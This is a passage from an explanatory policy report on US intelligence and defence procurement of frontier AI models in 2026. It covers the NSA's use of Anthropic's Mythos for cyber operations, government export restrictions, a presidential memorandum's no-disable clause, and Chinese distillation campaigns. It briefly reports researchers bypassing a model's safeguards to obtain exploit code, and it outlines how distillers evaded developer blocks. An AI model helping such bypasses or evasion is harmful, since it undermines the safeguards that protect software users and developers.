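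The Decoder argues that OpenAI undercut Anthropic by signing alone, and that a joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have left the Pentagon with far fewer options. That seems right for February, when the department had few other suppliers. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer every company the terms OpenAI had accepted. But common terms protect the public only if they are strict, and the buyer can accept loose ones. A pact among competitors might also raise antitrust problems.

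A limit on use prevents that use only if every supplier imposes it. If three companies forbid tracking Americans with purchased data and a fourth allows it, an agency can send that work to the fourth. Similarly, an official who gets a refusal from ChatGPT can paste the question into another model, and an office that dislikes being monitored can choose a supplier that doesn't monitor it. The limits would also have to bind resellers, or an agency could go through one to get around a developer's restrictions, as the Pentagon reportedly did in 2023.

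Even that would not cover open models. Michael said the department had deliberately included them, and once it has a copy of one, it may be able to run it without further consent from anyone. Because supplier contracts can't fully cover such use, a limit meant to apply to every model has to bind the agency itself, through a law or a government rule.

Other conditions are useful even if only one company insists on them. A developer that demands better protection for its weights makes its model harder to steal. One that reports its models' failures honestly helps every official who uses those models. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that officials with several models can compare their answers and learn that the systems differ.

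The closest thing to a common limit across suppliers came from the government. The Inquirer reported that the NSA's contract with Anthropic keeps the model away from Americans' data and leaves out "any lawful use", and that the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. If every supplier to the NSA worked under those terms, the agency could not escape them by switching models. The current White House or the next president could still change the terms.

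## The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos

OpenAI's decision to exclude the NSA made the agency more dependent on Anthropic, the one supplier the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the general public. The NSA was using it by mid-April. This is the most detailed public case of an intelligence agency as a customer for a frontier model, though most of the information comes from anonymous officials.

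### A model held back for its hacking ability

Mythos is a general-purpose model, and its skill at hacking comes from its skill with code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks it found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. Mythos found nearly all of these flaws without human direction and wrote working attacks for many of them. The UK's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially better at attacking computers than any model the institute had tested before.

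Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile states would soon have models like this, so it let defenders use Mythos first. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic planned to sell models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

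Anthropic imposed this restraint itself and exempted the NSA from it. Two sources told Axios in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, and one of them said the NSA was among the organizations with access that Anthropic had not named. It wasn't clear at the time what the agency was doing with the model. British intelligence had access through the UK institute.

On April 21, Axios reported that CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, did not have Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. The NSA, a spy agency, therefore had the model before the main civilian defender did. This may have less to do with the NSA's influence than with the state of CISA after a year of cuts by the administration. By June, CISA was testing Mythos too.

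The White House wanted more of the government to have access to Mythos. It was discussing this with Anthropic by April 16, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios found that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security. But the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more organizations use Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story, says this was because of the danger of spreading a hacking tool and because officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

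The second reason concerns the government's own access to the model. If Anthropic's computers were already busy, 70 new users could have slowed the model down for existing ones, including the NSA. Outsiders can't tell whether the White House objected for this reason or to protect the public from hackers, and it may have had both reasons. The opposition didn't last. By early June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic had expanded the program to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

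### Why the NSA could run Mythos but not the newest ChatGPT

Chips were the main practical obstacle to using new models on classified networks. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, a "superchip" that uses a lot of electricity and needs liquid cooling. Putting these chips in a data center designed for older machines means adding more power and a new cooling system.

A cloud company can't lend a classified network some of its ordinary machines the way it can move a commercial customer to another building with the right equipment. The agencies had also budgeted too little in earlier years, according to a May report from the New York Times carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies could do some work on unclassified networks, but that risked exposing secrets.

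Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Apart from its use in hacking, it was valuable to the NSA as a leading model that could run on the machines the agency already had. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA, which was under Hegseth's command, to continue using Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation.

The White House also approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly to build facilities that can support Grace Blackwell. That is 45 times the most Anthropic could have earned from its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, so the hardware may cost the agencies far more than the models. The administration redirected another $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

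When the $9 billion request became public in May, it still needed Congress's approval. No vote seems to have become public by early December, but Congress may have approved the money in secret, since it settles most intelligence spending in classified documents. Even with approval, the money would not have helped quickly, because Amazon and the other cloud companies would first have to build the data centers.

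The chip shortage probably strengthened Anthropic's position, because an agency that can run only one of the leading models has good reason to accept its supplier's terms. When the new chips arrive, the NSA should be able to run several, and Anthropic may find it harder to keep its terms. The money could also affect the agency's judgment, since intelligence officials who asked Congress for $9 billion to run frontier models would find it awkward to report that the next one is too dangerous to use.

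### The terms of the contract

In May, US officials said that Anthropic and the government were finalizing the NSA's classified contract, which would ban using the model on Americans' data and leave out the words "any lawful use". Nobody has publicly confirmed that they signed it, but Defense One wrote in August that the NSA had "gotten carveouts with the company".

The officials explained that the law already restricts the spy agencies' surveillance of Americans, so Anthropic's ban made little difference to them. Anthropic's other limit, on lethal autonomous weapons, would hardly affect an agency whose work is intercepting signals and breaking codes.

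This can't be the whole explanation, because the law also restricts what the military may do to Americans at home, so the same ban should have constrained the Pentagon fairly little. But Hegseth objected to a supplier setting any limit. He told Amodei that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), another New York Times report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Pentagon officials said that Anthropic had first proposed 25 pages of restrictions, and that months of argument had reduced these to two. By then, accepting the last two would have been a public defeat for the Pentagon. The NSA had no such history with Anthropic, and it needed the model.

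How much the NSA gave up depends on what "Americans' data" means. The agency can lawfully hold an intercepted call between a suspected arms dealer in Dubai and his cousin in Ohio because its target is foreign, but the call includes an American's words. If the contract forbids any use of Mythos on such calls, analysts will have to remove them before using the model on the rest, and they may not know who is American until somebody has listened. If the contract forbids only the deliberate targeting of Americans, it adds little to existing legal protections. The same question applies to defensive work, because the Pentagon's networks are full of personnel records. The contract presumably addresses this, but its text is secret.

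The two reported contract terms concern Americans' privacy. Neither restricts foreign hacking, even though Anthropic had held Mythos back because of its hacking ability.

### From its own systems to other people's

The NSA seems to have started with defense. It first used Mythos on its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* notes that Microsoft was a Glasswing partner and was probably also checking its products with Mythos.

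American hospitals and Chinese ministries may run the same Microsoft program. If the NSA finds a flaw in it and tells Microsoft, everybody gets a repair and the agency loses a way into the ministries' systems. If the agency says nothing, it can use the flaw until someone else finds it. Before Mythos, that could take years. It may now take only weeks, because 150 organizations are searching the same software with the same model and rival developers are close behind. A secret flaw is then less useful to the NSA and more likely to reach criminals, so the spread of these models gives the agency a stronger reason to report what it finds. The agency has less reason to report a flaw in equipment that only a foreign military uses, since no American needs the repair.

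In early June, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. About six Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency, helping it use the model and customize it for "specialized applications". The sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware summarizes the story in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

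*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether the engineers had helped with any live operation or had only set up and adapted the model. TechRepublic's wording is weaker than the headline's, saying that the NSA had begun "exploring" offensive use. Whether the engineers helped with live operations matters legally and to the engineers themselves, but perhaps less for judging what Anthropic contributed. An engineer who makes Mythos better at analyzing a common type of router has helped with every later operation using the model against that router, even without taking part in any of them.

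Offensive work does not appear to break Anthropic's rules. By January 2026, its policy for Claude Gov already allowed offensive cyber operations, and in April the company disclosed that it was discussing Mythos's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. But Anthropic had presented Glasswing as an effort to use those capabilities for defense. If the NSA first got the model through Glasswing, using it to attack foreign networks would go beyond the program's stated purpose and need separate permission, which the classified contract may provide.

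The engineers could also give Anthropic a narrow view of how the NSA uses its model, which the company doesn't have on the Pentagon's classified networks. Six people can't follow the work of an agency that employs tens of thousands, and an engineer who learned of a troubling operation could not describe it to colleagues in San Francisco who lack the clearance. Like any cleared employee, the engineer could raise it with the NSA's lawyers or inspector general.

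The August report in The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the most detailed account of the NSA's work with Mythos on foreign networks. Officials said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using them to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for potential weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials described the work on foreign networks as critical tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected systems.

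These descriptions leave open whether the NSA used the model on real foreign networks. An agency can build a copy of a foreign system in a laboratory, using equipment it has bought and what it knows from past spying, and test a model on it. That would be an experiment, whereas searching the actual network of a Chinese ministry would be an intelligence operation, even if the NSA stole nothing and called it a test. Defense One's paraphrase, that the agency was evaluating whether Mythos could identify weaknesses, could describe either.

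By then the government's position had become hard to follow. The Pentagon did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code, while the NSA was experimenting with a more powerful model from the same company. In mid-July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by September 1, and within a month told them they could wait. A former official recalled that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realized it had barred itself from using Mythos.

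Very little about the NSA's use of Mythos is on the record. NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba would not say in August which models the agency uses. Anthropic has confirmed that it works with "relevant national security agencies" but has not described the work. Still, it is fairly certain that the NSA uses Mythos, because several news organizations have separately reported it since April and a senator has publicly quoted the agency's director about it. It is also plausible that the agency has tested Mythos for offensive work, since two newspapers reported this two months apart. There is no comparable evidence that the agency has used Mythos in a live attack.

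### The test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to Gen. Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The Economist repeated the remark, and it spread quickly online.

The incident seems to have been less dramatic. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story, quotes an unnamed official who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together under Project Glasswing. Mythos identified certain weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, but the official said this doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The Economist's defense editor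 later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* explains that the work was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a system so that its owner can repair it.

An attacker who finds a weakness in a classified system still has to exploit it and get past further defenses. An outside attacker would first have to reach a network that isn't connected to the internet. Still, a list of weaknesses found in a few hours is alarming if human testers had missed them. The public doesn't know how many weaknesses Mythos found, how serious they were, or whether the model already had some access to the systems when it started.

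The tests more likely used Mythos Preview than its successor, Mythos 5, unless the agencies had early access to the newer model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two days before Warner spoke. The official said only "Mythos", though some later accounts connect the tests with Mythos 5.

Warner cited the test to argue that the government should have to evaluate frontier models before their release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Here a buyer helped safety in a way that an outside tester could not, since only agencies with classified networks could have run the test. Their finding reached a legislator who wanted to act on it, but it reached the public by accident, in a version that officials then had to correct anonymously. The NSA declined to comment.

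### The June export restrictions

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later, the government restricted both.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 widely and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
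| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| June 19 (apparent date) | Some NSA analysts learn that they will lose Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made government checks on new models voluntary.

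Anthropic later explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order protected nobody, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

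That account comes from a company that wanted its product back, but others supported parts of it. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They thought it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason. Their point also weakens the original case for holding Mythos back, which depended on Mythos being well ahead of other models.

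The government relented after Anthropic trained a new filter, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. When the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 in late June, it did not disclose how many organizations could use the model or how it had chosen them, according to GovConWire.

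The order did not target the NSA, since its staff are Americans. Some of its units still lost access to Mythos 5, probably for a technical reason. A copy installed on a classified network would have kept working whatever Anthropic did, as the Pentagon learned in court. The units that lost access must have used a service that Anthropic or a commercial cloud controlled, or lacked permission to continue. The US official quoted by The Economist's editor said that the red teams, whose authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing, lacked permission. Another person told Defense One that the NSA might still have earlier versions under prior arrangements.

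Hegseth's department had feared that Anthropic would cut off the military at a critical moment, but part of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of a government order. No public account gives the date when the NSA's units regained access.

The order shows that a government can impose restraint even when doing so somewhat hinders its own spies. It is weaker evidence that the government was willing to accept that setback, because officials were targeting foreigners and may not have foreseen that Anthropic would have to switch the model off for everyone. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the NSA asked for the restrictions. Access returned first to selected American organizations, on June 26, while the public was still waiting.

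The government also came out of the dispute with more access than before. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government evaluators, and set aside computing capacity for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. It may well make models safer, and it also benefits an agency that wants to use the models as well as check them.

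### Limits that cost the agency little

The NSA accepted a limit on its own use of Mythos and benefited from a limit on everyone else's. Neither hindered the agency much, since the first mostly matched what the law already required and the second kept a powerful hacking tool from nearly all of the agency's rivals while the agency had it. An agency would have accepted both limits whether it cared only about its mission or cared a great deal about safety, so we can't tell from this case how much the NSA cares about safety.

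Some of Anthropic's restraint did hinder the NSA's offensive work. Glasswing's partners were repairing flaws in software that foreign governments also use, and every repair closed a possible way for the NSA to break into their systems. There is no sign that the agency tried to slow the repairs. It may have judged that they helped American networks more than they hurt its own hacking, which would fit its defensive mission. Or it may have had no say, because Anthropic had chosen its partners before the government became closely involved.

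A remark in the August report gives the best hint of how officials would respond to a limit that deprived them of a useful model. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". He was referring to the Pentagon's quarrel with its supplier, and it is reasonable to object to losing a useful tool over a contract dispute. But his argument doesn't depend on why the agency would lose the model. US experts think that China is six months or less behind the best American models. Anyone who regards giving up Mythos as disarmament would presumably object just as strongly if the reason were a dangerous flaw in the model, unless China had to stop too.

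In October 2026, Anthropic widened access to Mythos by letting qualified security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. By then, the NSA had used the first version for about six months. As more defenders get such models, the agency loses some of the advantage it had when only a few dozen organizations could use them. To regain that advantage, it would need to get the next model before others do.

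## The June 2026 presidential memorandum on buying and protecting AI

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), telling the military and the intelligence agencies to get the best AI models quickly and to help the companies that make them keep foreign spies out. He had signed the executive order on testing new models three days earlier. NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024. The new memorandum binds agencies but not companies, so most of it affects suppliers only through their contracts.

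### Faster buying and the power to drop a supplier

Trump ordered that the most advanced models be provided "without delay" and set an October 3 deadline for revising the agencies' buying procedures. He also ordered a plan for more secure computing facilities, which the NSA had lacked when it wanted to run the newest versions of ChatGPT.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can do so for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform and may owe money, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head who still needs the company can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

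Under the memorandum, a company must not repeatedly violate policies on fast adoption, varied suppliers, dependable systems and accountability. The White House's text does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", though many readers took this requirement as a rule against suppliers that set limits. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of assessments from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes it that way, as does Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A supplier that bans mass surveillance in its contract, but has no means of enforcing the ban on a classified network, arguably violates none of the policies listed above. The NSA's reported contract with Anthropic, which keeps Mythos away from Americans' data, could therefore continue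 without an exception.

But officials decide what counts as a pattern, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue over how they apply it. A company that lost its contract would have to rely on the contract, a statute or the Constitution, as Anthropic did.

### What changed from the Biden memorandum

NSPM-11 and NSM-25 differ less about speed than the administration suggests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". But when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, promoted NSM-25, he warned that the country risked "squandering our hard-earned lead" if it didn't deploy AI faster, according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11.

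The limits on use changed more. NSM-25 came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact uses needing extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 has nothing comparable. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

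NSPM-11 itself contains a few bans. Agencies may not build or use AI that suppresses free speech, has an ideological slant built into it, or carries out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law and doesn't cover searches of legally bought data on Americans. EPIC also worries about the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

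Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. He wants Congress to decide, and to put the surveillance ban and the testing rules into law. Horowitz approves of making commanders answerable for how they use AI, but doubts that people will trust this White House to enforce it.

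Trump ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex to the memorandum, both due by September 3, so new limits may have followed. The policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The annex could add limits or exemptions, and the public would not know which.

NSPM-11 keeps the duty to test models but changes who tests them and why. Under Biden, frontier models went to NIST, a civilian standards body, for voluntary tests. Nguyen describes the new approach as bringing testing "in-house". Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that the memorandum never mentions the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. The memorandum instead required the NSA's director, acting for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence to propose standard test methods. Nguyen expects the government to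 build "independent evaluation", but the memorandum doesn't require the testers to be independent of the agencies that use the models.

The required tests check whether a system is secure and works as it should. They should catch a model that makes up facts or one that a foreign agent has tampered with. But they could easily miss the harm when a model works perfectly as part of a program that puts thousands of innocent people on a watch list. A category of high-impact uses is meant to catch that kind of problem.

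Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. The deadlines fit that interpretation fairly well. The standard test methods and the faster buying procedures were both due on October 3, so agencies did not have to wait for the test methods before using the new procedures, though they still had a general duty to test what they bought. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomes NSPM-11 on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing the memorandum's updated military policies and plans to hire technical staff.

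### The no-disable clause

The most disputed part of NSPM-11 responds to the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

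The clause covers what a supplier is able to do. If a company kept a remote off switch but promised never to use it, the agency would still have to get the switch removed.

There is a good security reason for this. If a developer can turn a model off from its own offices, a hacker who breaks into the developer's systems may be able to do so too, and a hostile state could wait for a crisis before trying. A well-meaning developer could also do damage, because an engineer who shuts off a misbehaving model may not know that a rescue team is relying on it that night.

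The wording is ambiguous, however, because the phrase about approval comes directly after "materially modify" and might apply only to modifications. In that case a supplier could never have the ability to disable a system, even with the government's permission. The White House probably meant the simpler version in its fact sheet, in which nobody can disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval".

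The clause's effect depends on where the model runs. Anthropic already could not access its own model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but OpenAI supplies its models through the cloud and runs the safety filters itself. If OpenAI tightened a filter and a model stopped answering certain questions, an official who needed those answers could reasonably complain that OpenAI had degraded the system. The clause could therefore give the government a veto over changes to one of OpenAI's main safeguards.

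Agencies may not yet have met the memorandum's aims. A week after Trump signed it, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched it off under the export restrictions.

### If a supplier finds a serious fault

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it supplied to an intelligence agency invents names when translating intercepts in one dialect, so analysts may be watching the wrong people. This example is hypothetical, but translation is one of the jobs agencies most want models to do.

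| What the developer might do | What the memorandum provides | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agency | Nothing forbids or requires it | A duty to report serious faults within, say, 24 hours |
| Supply a corrected model | Needs approval if the change is material | A deadline for the agency to test it and answer |
| Switch the model off | Agencies must ensure that the supplier can't do this on its own | A right to suspend the faulty function in an emergency |
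| Decline to sell the next version | Nothing forbids it | A minimum period of supply |
| Warn other customers | Nothing forbids it | Permission to share the fault without secret details |

The developer can always tell the agency, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. This is odd, because the definitions section includes "AI incident response", which covers dealing with technical malfunctions. The term doesn't appear anywhere else in the public text. The classified annex may use it, or the drafters may have cut the passage that did.

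After the warning, the agency decides whether to keep using the model. The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed", so the agency must be able to stop the translations itself. It is in some ways the right body to decide, since it knows which operations depend on them. But it would have to admit that months of its own reports might be wrong, and the memorandum sets no time limit for acting on a warning. An agency with a second model on its network could switch within a day, while one without a replacement might keep using the faulty model and tell analysts to be careful.

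A contract could deal with this in advance. For example, it could allow the developer to block translations from that dialect for 48 hours while the agency checks them, and require that everything else keep running. Because the government would have known about and approved the block when it signed, this should satisfy the no-disable clause, unless the stricter reading is correct and approval doesn't help. The developer would also need some access to the model. On an isolated network, the agency's own staff would have to do the blocking.

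A developer that switched off a model without such a term would take a large risk. It would probably breach its contract, and good motives might not protect it. In September, the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons. One shutdown is hardly a repeated pattern of conduct, but the agency could still end the contract for convenience.

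If the agency ignored the warning, the developer might want to go to Congress. Secrecy law would limit what it could reveal and to whom. A newer order, which Trump issued on November 20, could slow things down further. It tells federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials judge to be privileged, according to Crowell & Moring. If a committee asked the developer about the mistranslations, the developer would therefore have to tell the White House. A developer that went to Congress without being asked might fall outside the order, though its lawyers would probably advise caution.

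Under the clause, a responsible supplier can therefore only try to persuade the agency or rely on terms it negotiated beforehand. That is tolerable when both want a fault fixed, as they would with bad translations, but much less so when the supplier thinks a model is too dangerous and the agency thinks it is useful.

### The AI Security Center's partnerships

The protective half of NSPM-11 directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to build partnerships with "willing" companies. Besides help such as threat intelligence and staff vetting, companies may get technical support like that given to the defense industry, and take part in joint security research that they "cannot undertake alone".

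The NSA had started some of this work by September 2024, when the head of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies". The team wanted to share what the NSA knew about states that attack or misuse AI, so that the companies could disrupt the activity. The memorandum added a deadline, more departments and more kinds of help, including help against distillation.

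The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. On its web page, the NSA says the center's purpose is to promote the secure "development, integration, and adoption" of AI in national security systems and the defense industry. Helping the government use AI is therefore part of the center's job. According to Horizon, the center also reportedly advises an NSA and Cyber Command effort to put leading commercial models safely on the most secret systems.

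An expert at the center might warn a developer about Chinese hackers and, the same day, work on getting that developer's model onto an NSA network. These tasks fit together because both require the model to be secure. The center's role is more awkward when a model is secure and works as intended but shouldn't be in use yet. None of the help listed in the memorandum involves delaying or withholding a model, and a center that exists partly to promote adoption is unlikely to be the first to suggest it.

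The center also had to begin this work during a reorganization of the NSA. In early September, the agency's director told staff that it had 30 days to reorganize around five "mission centers", one of them for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the fate of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear. The deadline for the new partnerships fell at about the same time. The AI Security Center was evidently still working in October, when the NSA (2026) announced that it had joined CISA and NIST's testing center in issuing advice on how to prepare for and manage AI incidents.

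### The warning about Chinese distillation

The most substantial public product of the effort to protect AI is a warning that the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued on September 8, 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

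American developers block users in China, so the firms reached the models through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and through resellers whose systems hide who the user is. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Automated systems switched to another route whenever a developer blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers in case the developer was feeding them bad ones. The agencies recommend three defenses:

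- watching for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum
- subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copying pays less
- comparing records across developers, cloud companies and resellers

The comparison matters because the firms spread their requests over several providers, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. An intelligence agency can help put the parts together. It can also judge what the Chinese government knows, which a company mostly can't. The second defense is riskier because a university that runs thousands of questions overnight could be mistaken for someone copying the model and get worse answers without knowing it.

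Much of the accusation was already public before the September warning, which mainly added names, methods, and lists of the models copied. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had written to agency heads about "industrial-scale campaigns" in April. CNAS (2026) noted that Anthropic had accused MiniMax by early June.

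At least one of those lists doesn't match the dates given for it. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a group of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the group includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The error doesn't undermine the general charge, but it suggests that developers should check the details against their own records.

The warning helps safety as well as business, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But it places no requirements on the agencies as buyers, so the NSA can support every measure in it and still get each new model as early as before.

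### What the NSA said in December

In a short statement on December 8, the NSA said that foreign spies "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the developers on a collective defense. The agency concluded that this work keeps the technology secure so that companies can develop it "at full speed with confidence" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

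The NSA's statement appeared to answer reports that it had pressed companies to pause research on code-breaking, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Those reports gave the agency a reason to stress speed that week. The statement is still unusually clear that the agency sees security partnerships as a way to allow fast development, and the agency denies slowing that development. The statement named no companies and described no attacks, so it is weak evidence of how much help companies get or how well that help works.

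### Suppliers out of favor

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether a company that has quarreled with the government gets the same protection. Under NSPM-11, a company needs only to be willing, and doesn't have to sell to the government or accept particular contract terms. The rule on ending contracts also allows exceptions for "threat intelligence sharing" and for testing, so the drafters apparently expected that an agency might not want a company as a supplier but still find it worth working with. But each exception lasts at most a year, and an agency head can refuse to grant it.

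The government has publicly defended Anthropic's models as readily as any other company's. In July, while it was fighting Anthropic in court, the administration accused Moonshot of copying the company's Fable model, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. The September warning lists versions of Claude among the targets of all six Chinese firms. This makes sense even if officials dislike Anthropic, because a copy of Claude would still be useful to China.

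Public warnings reach every company equally, but the more valuable help is private, such as a classified briefing about a particular group of hackers or a check on an engineer whom a foreign service may have recruited. Agencies choose who gets this help, and they could quietly give less of it to a company that resists their contract terms. There is no public sign that they have done this to Anthropic, whose engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA in June. A smaller developer with nothing the agency needed would be in a weaker position, and it might not know that it was getting less help than its competitors.

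## The NSA as tester of models it also wants to use

NSPM-11 gave the NSA a role in protecting AI companies. An executive order that President Trump signed three days earlier, on June 2, 2026, puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which of their models are good enough at hacking for the government to ask for early access. Those are also the models the NSA has most reason to want for its own work.

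### What the order says

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack, and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. In the White House's text, the two fit together roughly like this:

1. The agencies set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
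2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

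"The determination" could mean choosing the threshold or judging whether a particular model meets it. Defense One, like most readers, takes it to cover individual models.

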